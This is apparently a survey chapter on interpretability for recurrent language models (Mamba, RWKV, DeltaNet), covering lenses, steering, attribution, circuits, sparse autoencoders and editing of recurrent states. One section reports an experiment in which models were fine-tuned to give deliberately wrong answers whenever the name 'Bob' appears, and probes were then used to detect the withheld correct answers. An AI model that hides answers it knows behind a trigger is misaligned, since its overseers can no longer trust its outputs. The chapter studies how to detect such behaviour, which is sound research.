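### The first broad test on Mamba and RWKV

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried all these methods on recurrent models in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* They trained tuned lenses for Mamba models with 790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-v4, and compared them with lenses for Pythia transformers. All the models were trained on the same text collection.

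The lenses worked much as they do on transformers. At every layer the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth. Mamba and RWKV therefore also build their predictions gradually across layers.

The clearest difference was in Mamba's early layers, where the logit lens did much worse than on RWKV-v4. Mamba has tied embeddings, so it uses the same table to turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into scores. If the table gives "cat" the vector (1, 0) and "sat" the vector (0.2, 1), the residual stream at "cat" is (1, 0) before any layer has acted. A lens that ignores normalisation then gives "cat" a score of 1 and "sat" a score of 0.2, so it predicts the token the model has just read. Even the tuned lens returned input tokens from Mamba's earliest layers. The effect comes from the tied embeddings rather than recurrence, so a transformer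 with tied embeddings should show a similar effect.

#### Steering the residual stream and the state

Paulo and colleagues' steering tests compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same data, and the 7-billion-parameter RWKV-v5 with Llama-2-7B-chat. The questions each had two possible answers and covered seven behaviours, including accepting modification, survival instinct, hallucination, sycophancy and refusal.

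The researchers had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, but the effects were generally somewhat smaller than in the transformers. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.2 in the transformer BTLM (for hallucination). Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed in some models. RWKV responded less strongly than Llama-2 to some steering vectors but more consistently across layers. These figures come from the most responsive layer for each behaviour, so the effect at a typical layer would be smaller. RWKV and Llama-2 also had different training data, so architecture may not explain the difference between them.

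State steering applies the same subtraction to the recurrent state:

v_state = mean(Sₗ | behaviour) − mean(Sₗ | opposite)

Steering the state also changed the behaviour of both recurrent models. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller effect than the sum of the two, probably because changing the residual stream already alters what later layers write to their states. For Mamba's survival instinct, adding state steering to residual-stream steering slightly weakened the response.

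One practical advantage of steering through the state is that a single change can affect a whole answer. The researchers added the vector at every token position during generation for ordinary steering, but only once, at the last token before the answer, for state steering. For RWKV-v5, they subtracted the state after "Write in English" from the state after "Use French" and added half the difference. When they asked for a story about dogs, the model wrote one in French. They demonstrated this with only a few prompts and did not measure how long the effect lasts. The added content decays like anything else in the state, but the French words already written would also make further French more likely.

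#### Correct answers in models that give false ones

In the last experiment, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors if it contained "Bob". They trained probes on the residual stream for easy questions with "Alice", then tested whether the same probes could find the correct answers to hard questions with "Bob".

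The probes worked for most tasks. The best one, which uses the difference between the average vectors for the two labels, had an average AUROC of 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM. Logistic regression scored 0.76 and 0.69. Results varied a lot between tasks. On Mamba, the best probe scored 0.98 for sentiment but close to 0.5, which is chance level, for modular arithmetic and squaring.

Two methods that need no labels did worse when trained on a mixture of "Alice" and "Bob" questions, and one fell to 0.54 on both models. A detector that flags unusual patterns in the probe outputs distinguished "Bob" questions from "Alice" questions with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM.

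A recurrent model can therefore represent a correct answer that it doesn't give, and a simple probe can often find it. However, the researchers deliberately trained the models to make these errors and knew what triggered them. The probes were also applied to the residual stream, so these results don't show how well a probe would work on the recurrent state.

Later experiments support the use of probes, but Yarden and colleagues' phonebook tests showed that a probe can find information in the residual stream that the layer then fails to store properly. Later work has also produced much stronger steering effects for narrow targets, such as a single name in the study of Mamba's name circuit below.

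### The attention-like matrix of a Mamba layer

Attention weights show how much each earlier token contributes to a layer's output. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that a Mamba layer has an equivalent, which we can calculate from its gates. To find it, we can unroll Mamba's update from a starting state of zero, as in the proof by Merrill and colleagues. The state is then a sum of all the inputs so far, each multiplied by its own B and by every later A. For one input channel, reading this state with Cᵢ gives the output

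yᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢ(Aᵢ … Aⱼ₊₁)Bⱼxⱼ, summed over j from 1 to i

The factor in front of xⱼ is the influence of token j on token i:

influence(i, j) = Cᵢ(Aᵢ … Aⱼ₊₁)Bⱼ

Bⱼ sets how strongly the layer writes token j, the A's set how much of it remains by token i, and Cᵢ sets how the layer reads the result there. When i = j, no A's apply and the influence is CᵢBᵢ.

If a sequence has three tokens and the state is a single number, with A₂ = 0.9, A₃ = 0.5, B = (2, −1, 1) and C = (1, 1, 3), then the influence of token 1 on token 3 is C₃A₃A₂B₁ = 3 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 2.7.

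| Output at | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 1.8 | −1 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 2.7 | −1.5 | 3 |

If the inputs are x = (1, 2, 1), the last row gives y₃ = 2.7 − 3 + 3 = 2.7. The recurrence gives the states 2, −0.2 and 0.9, and multiplying the last one by C₃ = 3 also gives 2.7.

Unlike softmax weights, which are positive and add up to 1, these entries can be negative and have no fixed sum. Each entry also depends on the tokens between the two it relates. If token 2 had a large gate and A₂ fell to 0.1, the influence of token 1 on token 3 would drop from 2.7 to 0.3. In softmax attention, the tokens between a query and a key affect their match only through what earlier layers have already mixed in.

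The same idea works for delta-rule layers. With the matrices Mₜ that combine decay and correction, the value written at token i contributes to the output at token t with weight

βᵢ kᵢᵀMᵢ₊₁ … Mₜqₜ

Anyone with the weights and the transcript can calculate these numbers, but there are many of them. Mamba has a separate matrix for each channel, while a transformer has one for each head. A 370-million-parameter Mamba model has 48 layers with at least 1,024 channels each, so it has more than 49,000 matrices for each text.

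### What the matrix leaves out

The matrix describes only the recurrent step. Before it, a Mamba layer applies a convolution, a short filter that blends each token with the few before it, so "token j" in the matrix already includes information from earlier tokens. After the recurrent step, the layer multiplies the output by another gate, computed from the current token, and applies a final linear projection. Either can suppress a contribution that looks large in the matrix.

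The matrix also covers only one layer. In higher layers, the vector at each position already contains information from earlier tokens, so a large entry for position j may reflect a token well before j. Because A, B and C depend on the text, the matrix for one text doesn't show what would happen if we changed a word.

Ali and colleagues combined attention matrices across layers using attention rollout, a method from transformer research. Rollout averages the matrices over all channels in a layer, adds the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results across layers. A second version, Mamba-Attribution, uses gradients to include the output gate. Averaging over channels loses detail because positive and negative influences can cancel.

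#### LaTIM

In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) calculate each token's contribution as a vector instead of a single number. They follow token j through the convolution, the recurrence, the output gate and the final matrix. The length of the resulting vector shows how much token j contributed to the layer's output at token i.

An exact split isn't possible because, after the convolution, Mamba applies the SiLU function, SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), to the blended tokens. If two tokens each contribute 1 to the blend, the layer computes SiLU(2) = 1.76, but applying the function to each part separately gives 0.73 + 0.73 = 1.46. LaTIM still applies it separately, because this produced a lower error than the other approximations the researchers tried. When they removed the function from a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model and continued training it, the split became exact and translation quality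 hardly changed (83.3 against 83.4 on a standard score).

To test LaTIM, Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to copy strings of 50 tokens. Each copied token should depend mainly on its original or a close neighbour, so the correct dependencies are known. On Mamba-2, LaTIM found these pairs with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for the hidden attention matrix. On Mamba-1, the scores were much closer, at 0.88 for LaTIM and 0.84 for the hidden attention matrix.

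Translation provided a second test, since people can mark which German word corresponds to which English one. On a 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 model, the best-layer alignment error rate was 0.46 for LaTIM and 0.84 for the hidden attention matrix, where 0 is perfect. LaTIM's error rose to 0.68 when it combined all layers into one map, so tracing influence through the whole network is still much harder than through a single layer.

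LaTIM also helped explain retrieval errors. When a text contained several keys, each with its own number, a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model often failed to focus on the right key. The hidden attention matrix did not reveal this and often highlighted misleading tokens.

#### MambaLRP

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba. This method starts with the score of the model's prediction and works backwards, one layer at a time, to divide it among the inputs. The shares should always add up to the original score. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found three places in Mamba where the usual calculation, gradient times input, breaks this rule.

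The output gate is the easiest of the three problems to check. There the layer multiplies two paths that both depend on the input x, so in the simplest case the output is x². If x = 3, the output is 9 and the gradient is 6, so gradient times input gives 18, twice the output. MambaLRP treats half the output as a constant, which brings the total back to 9. The other two problems come from the SiLU function and the input-dependent A, B and C. MambaLRP treats the sigmoid part of SiLU and all of A, B and C as constants.

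The MambaLRP paper tested explanations by deleting words. If a method ranks words correctly, deleting the least relevant ones first should barely change the prediction, and deleting the most relevant ones first should quickly damage it. The score measures the gap between these two effects. On film reviews with a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, MambaLRP scored 1.25, a standard version of relevance propagation 0.96, Mamba-Attribution 0.63 and attention rollout 0.43. In a separate comparison on film reviews, removing the rule for A, B and C cut MambaLRP's score from 1.98 to 0.58, while removing either of the other two rules made little difference.

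Researchers can also use MambaLRP to detect when a model gives a correct answer but relies on irrelevant text, a problem that accuracy scores miss. In a passkey test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the position of the passkey with the positions of the words that MambaLRP ranked highest.

LaTIM is probably the better choice for examining one layer and MambaLRP for explaining a whole prediction. In Pitorro and Treviso's copying experiment, MambaLRP scored 0.40, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. But among methods that combine all layers, it did better than LaTIM in translation, with an error of 0.50 against 0.68. Pitorro and Treviso say that LaTIM could be extended to DeltaNet, but hybrid models might need further changes.

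### Where Mamba recalls facts

Attribution methods estimate influence from the model's calculations, while causal tracing measures it by changing an internal vector and observing the result. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) uses causal tracing to find where Mamba-2.8B recalls facts, and compares the results with those for Pythia-2.8B.

They first ran the model on a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", which leads to "basketball". They then replaced the name with "Pelé", so the answer became "soccer". Finally, they repeated the second run but copied in one vector from the first, and measured how far this restored the original answer:

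effect = (p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

Each p is the probability of "basketball". If p were 0.8 with Jordan, 0.1 with Pelé and 0.45 after the vector was copied, the copy would have restored half the difference.

Across 400 facts, the tokens that mattered most in Mamba were the last token of the subject's name, in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt, in the later layers. Transformers show the same pattern. Mamba's residual stream had a strong effect only at the subject up to layer 46, and a full effect at the end of the prompt after that. This switch was sharper than in Pythia.

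The division of work within layers was less clear. In transformers, feed-forward parts matter at the subject and attention at the end of the prompt. In Mamba, the output of the recurrent step also mattered mainly at the end, but no component specialised in the subject. The final matrix of each layer mattered in both places.

#### Editing facts and blocking information

The researchers also changed facts with ROME, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME treats a weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value for each key. To make the model answer "England" instead of "France" when asked which country Emmanuel Macron leads, it finds a key k for the subject and a value v that produces the new answer. It then adds a small matrix Δ so that

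(W + Δ)k ≈ v

In its simplest form, ROME's update is the delta rule with β = 1, applied to the model's permanent weights instead of its state. It therefore changes the information available to the model in every conversation.

In tests on 2,000 facts, ROME worked in a range of early and middle layers of Mamba, as it does in transformers. It worked best on the layer's final matrix, which fits the tracing results. It also has the same limits as in transformers. Meng and colleagues note that each edit changes one fact in one direction, so changing "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" doesn't change "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle."

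For some relations, Mamba and Pythia retrieve facts simply enough that we can replace the computation from the subject's vector to the answer with one matrix multiplication and one addition. This replacement gave the right answer for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia.

Attention knock-out transferred least well. In a transformer, researchers can stop one token from reading another by setting an attention weight to zero. In Mamba, the convolution and the SiLU function mix neighbouring tokens before the recurrence, which makes it hard to remove one token's effect on one later token. Sen Sharma and colleagues instead replaced a token's input to the convolution with an average, but this could only block its influence on all later tokens together.

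Blocking the words that express the relation, such as "professionally played", in the early and middle layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to half. Blocking the subject mattered in the earliest layers and again in layers 43 to 48. This pattern resembles the flow of information in transformers, but the test also affected the tokens in between, so it couldn't isolate the last token's role.

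Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the shared pattern comes from reading text in order. The end of a name is the first point at which a model can recognise the subject, whatever its architecture.

### A circuit for finding the missing name

A circuit is a small part of a network that can carry out a task by itself. The best-known example in transformers completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes how some attention heads in GPT-2 Small help the model answer "Mary" and others suppress "John". According to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), the "name mover" heads attend from the last word to the name that has appeared only once and copy it to the output.

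Mamba has no attention heads, so its circuit for identifying indirect objects must work differently from a transformer's. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a 370-million-parameter model that completed about 96 per cent of their sentences correctly. Most experiments used sentences with three names. In one example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and Lauren and Isaac then give a necklace to someone, so the model should answer "Lucas".

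One test of which layers matter replaced layer inputs with those from a sentence with a different name. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. Another test stopped every layer from passing sentence-specific information between tokens, then restored layers one at a time until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. Layer 39 always had to be restored first, and layer 15 was also in every final set of restored layers. Layer 0 was in only 18 per cent of these sets, so it mostly processes each token separately.

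Layer 39 writes a name to its state one token late. If the text is "Lucas and", the convolution carries information about "Lucas" forward, and the layer writes it to the state at "and". Replacing individual parts of the convolution confirmed this. A search for where a name enters the state therefore also needs to cover the next token.

They then changed the answer by editing what layer 39 writes. For each name, they averaged the inputs to the recurrent step over 50 to 100 sentences. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the model favour the new name more than 95 per cent of the time. This works like a steering vector, but it targets a name, which is much narrower than sycophancy or refusal.

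The averages were interchangeable among the first three positions in the sentence. Swapping them between a name's first and second appearance worked much less well, so earlier layers must already have marked which names were repeated. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do not explain how those layers do this or how the layers after 39 decode the answer. The search methods transferred well, but the resulting explanation is less complete than the one for GPT-2 Small.

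### Comparing features across architectures

Circuit analysis explains one task at a time, while sparse autoencoders give a broader view by describing each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as a punctuation mark or a topic.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, with 24,576 features per layer. They ran both models on a million tokens and paired each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. The average correlation was 0.74. Even models with the same architecture learn somewhat different features when trained from different random starts, and for two such Pythia models the average was 0.76. For two sets of autoencoders trained on the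 same model, it was 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the random start did. A repeat with RWKV supported the same conclusion.

The features that matched best between Pythia and Mamba were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Matching features tended to appear at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers would typically have its counterpart around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

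Wang and colleagues also examined induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts B when A appears again. Mamba's induction circuit resembled a transformer's, except that Mamba again wrote a token's information to the state one position late. This agrees with what Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found in a larger model. The delay may help with induction, because when the layer reads B it also has access to A and can store the two together. The recurrent layers of Kimi K3 also blend neighbouring tokens with a short filter, so they may do the same, but neither study tested them.

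A newer comparison reports even closer agreement, but on weaker evidence. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They matched each Mamba feature to the Pythia feature that overlapped with it most, measuring overlap as the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They classified 99.98 per cent of the features as aligned.

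However, they chose the cut-off for "aligned", 0.35, after seeing the scores, and no pair scored above 0.42. Even in the best pair, the two features were active together on fewer than half of the tokens that activated either. Two unrelated features that are each active on a random half of all tokens would have an overlap of one third. The paper reports no random baseline, so we can't tell how much of the overlap is due to chance.

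Nagaraj and colleagues also describe a Mamba feature that responds to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capital letters in foreign words. The closest Pythia feature responds only to line breaks after times in tables. The researchers suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated details. But this is only one pair of features, and Mamba's dictionary was smaller, with 12,288 entries compared with Pythia's 32,768. A smaller dictionary could also cause one feature to combine unrelated details, even if the state had plenty of room.

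## Reading and changing the recurrent state

Lenses, sparse autoencoders and most probes read the residual stream, but a purely recurrent model carries earlier text forward only in the recurrent state and a small convolution buffer. Paulo and colleagues showed that adding the difference between two states can change a model's answers, which doesn't require knowing what the states contain. Finding out what they contain is harder, partly because a state differs from a token's vector in several ways.

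### What makes a state hard to read

A state has no separate entry for each token. In the 2×2 example with overlapping keys, the top-left number, 4.2, is the sum of 3 from the first write and 1.2 from the second, and the matrix stores only the total. Researchers call this sharing of the same numbers by several pieces of information superposition.

Old content can also move to different coordinates. Suppose a Mamba-3 layer stores a fact as the pair (1, 0), and each new token rotates the pair by 30 degrees. After three tokens, the pair is (0, 1). A probe that reads only the first number would find the fact at the start and miss it three tokens later, even though the state still holds it. In a real model the angle varies from token to token, so researchers have to undo the rotations before comparing states from different positions.

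The current token produces a query that determines which part of the state the layer reads. If the state is (5, 2), the query (1, 0) returns 5 and the query (0, 1) returns 2. Information can stay in the state unread until a token with a suitable query arrives, so the layer's current output can omit information that the state holds.

One KDA layer of Kimi K3 has a state of 1,572,864 numbers. If we labelled 1,000 such states by coin toss, a linear probe would have far more weights than examples and could almost certainly reproduce every label. Probes therefore have to be tested on new texts. Comparing probes of the same size also helps. Yarden and colleagues flattened each layer's state into one long vector for their phonebook probes, but they did this for both the flagged and the unflagged prompts, so probe size can't explain the difference between them.

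### Probes that miss what is there

A badly designed probe can also miss information that the state holds. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, tested whether the final state of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model works as a summary of a sentence. They averaged the 16 state numbers in each channel into one, then trained a small classifier on the results. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, the classifier gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences, 322 of which were unacceptable. A classifier that used the layer's outputs, averaged over the sentence, did better than chance.

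Wagh and Singh attribute the failure to the geometry of the states. The averaged states of unrelated sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999 (1 means identical directions). States this similar can still hold information that distinguishes the sentences. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but the sign of the second number separates them. Subtracting their average, (100, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

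Averaging the 16 numbers may also have removed information. For example, the pairs (3, −3) and (0, 0) have the same average, but a layer that uses only the first number can distinguish them. The averaged state still gave 79 per cent accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews, where guessing gives about 50, so the vectors contained some information. The CoLA result is therefore better evidence about this probe than about Mamba's memory.

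Extreme values cause similar trouble in RWKV. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) compared three 1.5-billion-parameter versions and found that the states of versions 5 and 6 regularly had entries in the thousands, while the entries in version 7 stayed around 1 even in long texts. A single entry of 5,000 can dominate a measure of similarity between two states, so it makes sense to rescale each entry before training a probe.

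Another option is to train the model to produce states that are easy to use. *EmbeddingRWKV* (2026) does this for document search, storing the state of each document and reusing it to rank results. This shows that a state can represent a text, but not how readable an ordinary language model's state is.

### Rebuilding a text from its state

Reconstructing the text is a more demanding test. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) ran texts through a Mamba model with frozen weights and copied its final state and convolution buffer into a second Mamba model, the decoder. They trained a separate decoder for each text length to reproduce the original text.

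For the 130-million-parameter model, the overlap between the original and reconstructed text was 98.6 out of 100 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. Larger models generally did better. As in the copying tests, limited capacity probably doesn't explain the decline, because 256 arbitrary tokens take only about 4,000 bits.

Hossain and colleagues also measured which tokens the reconstructions omitted. If a word occurs four times in the original and three times in the reconstruction, its omission rate is 25 per cent. In news texts of 256 tokens, the rate for numbers was 50.8 per cent with the smallest model and 22.7 per cent with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. In one example, "42" was reconstructed as "57". The reconstructions were also worse for names of organisations and for tweets in African American Vernacular English. The types of token omitted most often tended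 to be rare in Mamba's training data.

These scores can understate or overstate what the state holds. A decoder may fail to extract information that is still there, or it may guess predictable words that the state has lost. Giving the decoder a state from an unrelated text would show how much it can guess. Numbers are hard to guess, which may partly explain their high omission rate.

### The Jacobian lens

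The Jacobian lens avoids some of these problems because it doesn't need labelled examples. It estimates which words a vector inside the network makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the lens for transformers in 2026, and Wang and Reid adapted it later that year in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*.

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Its entry at row a and column b is the rate at which output a changes when input b changes slightly. For the residual stream x at some layer, the lens uses the average Jacobian

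J = average of ∂Z/∂x

where Z is the sum of the last layer's vectors at the current and all later tokens. Wang and Reid averaged over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, each cut to at most 128 tokens. They then multiplied a vector by J and applied the model's usual last steps:

scores = Norm(Jx)U

Unlike the tuned lens, which learns its correction by training, the Jacobian lens takes J directly from the network's derivatives.

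To read a recurrent state, Wang and Reid replaced x with the flattened state s. A change in the state can affect the output through the layer's readout at the current token and through the state carried to later tokens. The full-path lens counts both effects. The readout-only lens counts only the effect through the current readout, though higher layers may still pass that readout on to later tokens.

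For example, suppose the state is one number that halves at every token. One unit of it adds 2 to the final vector if the layer reads it at token 1, 3 at token 2 and 1 at token 3. At token 1, the readout-only derivative is 2. The full-path derivative also includes later readings of what is left:

2 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25 = 3.75

For Mamba-3, Wang and Reid expressed every state in the coordinates of the current token before averaging, which removes the problem of rotating content.

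An average Jacobian can fit a particular text badly. Wang and Reid computed exact derivatives for Mamba-2's residual stream in 200 other passages. Derivatives from different passages were almost unrelated in the first layer, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.03, but more alike in a late layer, at 0.54. Wang and Reid didn't repeat this check for the recurrent state, but the state may also contain words that the lens fails to show.

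### What the lens finds in Mamba's states

The study covered Mamba-1 (2.8 billion parameters), Mamba-2 (2.7 billion) and two 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Mamba-3, one that writes a single input per step and one that writes several. It compared them with the transformer Pythia-2.8B and the hybrid Nemotron 3.5.

Wang and Reid used six families of prompts that call for an unstated intermediate concept:

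- Multihop questions need one fact to reach another.
- Multilingual prompts map a concept between languages.
- Order-of-operations prompts need an intermediate result in arithmetic.
- Poetry prompts test for a word the model may be preparing to use.
- Association prompts point to a related concept.
- Typo prompts contain a misspelt word whose correct form is the concept.

The score depends on the concept's best rank in the lens's word list in any layer. A rank of 1 gives a score of 1, a rank of 10 gives 0.5, and a rank of 100 or worse gives 0. The scores therefore measure how visible the concept is, not how often the model answers correctly. For Mamba-2, with the full-path lens, they were:

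| Task family | Residual stream | State | Both combined | State with scrambled coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

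The last column is a control in which Wang and Reid rearranged the numbers in the state in a fixed way before applying the lens. This keeps the quantity and values of the numbers but breaks their match with the lens. Scores then fell close to zero in most families, so the size of the state doesn't explain the results. The exception is poetry, where the real state scored only 0.052 more than the scrambled one. Both scores were low, so the lens found little there.

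The state's advantage for order of operations is smaller than it appears in the table. On the residual stream, the tuned lens scored 0.666 and the logit lens 0.647, compared with 0.460 for the Jacobian lens. The gap between the state's 0.795 and the best residual-stream score is therefore about 0.13 instead of 0.34. For typo correction, none of the residual-stream lenses came close to the state's 0.706.

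The gain from combining the two readings also needs careful interpretation, because the score rose in four of the six families even when Wang and Reid added a scrambled state to the residual stream. In poetry, the scrambled state raised the score from 0.029 to 0.092, and the real state raised it to 0.114. Multihop questions give much better evidence that the state adds something, because the scrambled state lowered the score from 0.475 to 0.431 while the real one raised it to 0.679.

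In the other Mamba models, the state beat the residual stream in four or five families, although this count used whichever version of the state lens did best in each. All these comparisons are between places inside the network, and none includes a reader of the prompt, who could often work out the same concept from the text.

### How long concepts stay readable

In one prompt, Mamba-2 had to complete a sentence by naming the country on the northern border of the US state where the Space Needle is located. The answer is "Canada", and the prompt doesn't mention Seattle, the city where the Space Needle stands. In layer 28, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the last token. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model read "its northern border", then returned to first place at the end.

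This doesn't happen with every concept. Mamba-2 correctly answered "5" to a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald. "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end but never entered the state lens's top 100.

Wang and Reid then gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words were among the lens's top five in at least one layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the average was 7.5 for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2, 5.9 for Mamba-3 and 3.1 for Nemotron, compared with 2.1 for the residual stream of Pythia.

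These counts depend heavily on the method. Reading all 63 available layers of Mamba-1 instead of a small selection raised its count from 0.3 to 7.5. Another method, which splits the lens's output into a few word directions, found 18.7 words. The lists contained long runs of countries, names and cities. A model processing a run of countries will tend to rank other countries highly, so some earlier words could reach the top five by chance. Counting similar words that reached the top five but were not on the list would show how many. The models never had to repeat the words, so the test doesn't measure how many they could recall.

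### Editing a concept

If a state contains a readable direction for "Canada", we can try to replace it with the direction for "Brazil". Let a and b be the lens directions for "Canada" and "Brazil", both of length 1. One method, coordinate exchange, swaps the state's coordinates along a and b. With a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), it turns the state (3, 1) into (1, 3). But it turns (−2, 1) into (1, −2), which moves the state away from "Brazil".

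Wang and Reid's alternative, sign-guarded steering, always pushes from the old word towards the new one:

s′ = s + |s·a|(b − a)

It turns (3, 1) into (0, 4) and (−2, 1) into (−4, 3).

They tested both methods on prompts such as "Name a country", counting an edit as successful if the new word entered the model's top five next tokens. The table gives the success rates. The random edits were the same size as the guarded ones, and the rate shown for them is from the most successful of three.

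| Model | Exchange, state and residual stream | Guarded, state and residual stream | Guarded, state only | Random, state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 19% | 96% | 65% | 0% |
| Mamba-2 | 34% | 99% | 77% | 0% |
| Mamba-3 | 28% | 93% | 91% | 1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 21% | 100% | 79% | 3% |

Editing the state alone can therefore control which word the model outputs, and the random edits show that an edit's direction matters. On Mamba-2, reversing the guarded edit produced no successes. Guarded edits and exchanges differ in size, so the table doesn't show which is more efficient. When Wang and Reid limited guarded edits of Mamba-2's state to a small fixed size, successes fell from 258 to 49 out of 335.

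A separate test inserted a word such as "lightning" into the state and asked the model which thought it detected. The prompt already included the start of an answer saying that there was an inserted thought. Nemotron predicted the inserted word as the next token in 93 of 99 trials, Mamba-3 in 49 of 101, Mamba-2 in 4 of 99, and Mamba-1 in none. Naming the word after this prompt is much easier than noticing an edit without being told, and it doesn't show that a model can describe its normal state.

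#### Saying a concept without using it

The edits did much worse when the answer required another step. If the answer is Einstein's first name, an edit that replaces Einstein with Newton should change it from "Albert" to "Isaac". With guarded edits to both the state and the residual stream, all four recurrent models in this test predicted "Newton" instead.

This was the usual failure. Each model answered 90 such questions under guarded edits:

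| Model | Right new answer, state edited | Right new answer, both edited | Edited concept itself, both edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 1 | 4 | 55 |
| Mamba-2 | 2 | 6 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 | 16 | 0 | 74 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 5 | 1 | 73 |

Coordinate exchange gave the right new answer in 6 to 15 cases. When it failed, the model usually kept its original first token. Before any edit, the models answered only 20 to 49 of the 90 questions correctly.

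Mamba-3 provides the best evidence that a model can use an edited state in a further inference. Edits to its state succeeded in 16 cases, compared with one for random edits and one with no edit. In one case, the question was about the organ an elephant smells with, and replacing the elephant with a snake in the state changed the model's answer to "tongue". When Wang and Reid also edited the residual stream, the model answered "snake". Pushing the model strongly towards a word may make it say that word before it can apply the relation, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

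### Replacing a single write

Lens edits change a state that many tokens have built up. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) instead examines what each token adds. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, one token's write is an outer product, so Young trained a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary entries are also outer products. Each entry can therefore replace a real write.

The main test used Qwen3.5-0.8B. At 4,851 positions in three layers, Young replaced a head's write with the dictionary entry most active there, deleted the write, or inserted a random entry. At 92.4 per cent of positions, the dictionary entry kept the final probabilities closer to the original than deletion did. Deletion is a more useful comparison than the random entry, because a random write adds noise to the state and can do more damage than no write.

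Young also derived a formula for how a small edit changes the score of a later token. It multiplies the share of the edit that survives the decay by the edit's match with the later query and its match with that token's output vector. For eight dictionary entries, the formula explained about 98 per cent of the variation in the measured effects. It leaves out the corrections that later keys make, so it works best when those keys barely overlap with the edit.

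During text generation, Young used the formula to choose a direction and wrote it into three consecutive positions at three times the normal strength. Tokens that the model had ranked between 100 and 1,000 then appeared in every continuation, up from a third.

On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, replacement did no better than chance in the layer tested. On a small Mamba-2 model, replacement worked, but the formula and the generation edits did not. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start reproduced fewer than 1 per cent of its entries, so we shouldn't treat the entries as the model's own basic units of memory.

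### Decodable, retained and used

These experiments support different kinds of claims. Information is decodable if some stated method can extract it from the state. It is retained if different earlier inputs still lead to different states after the same later text. It is causally used if changing it in the state changes the model's output in the way we would expect from its meaning.

Information decoded from the state may not have been stored there since it first appeared. The lens kept decoding "Seattle" from the state, but the layer could have written it again at each token, using information about the prompt from other layers. To test retention, we can change one early word, keep all later tokens the same, and compare the resulting states. *DeltaTrace* (2026) helps us choose the word. It works backwards from an output through every update of a Gated DeltaNet memory and gives each input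 token a positive or negative score.

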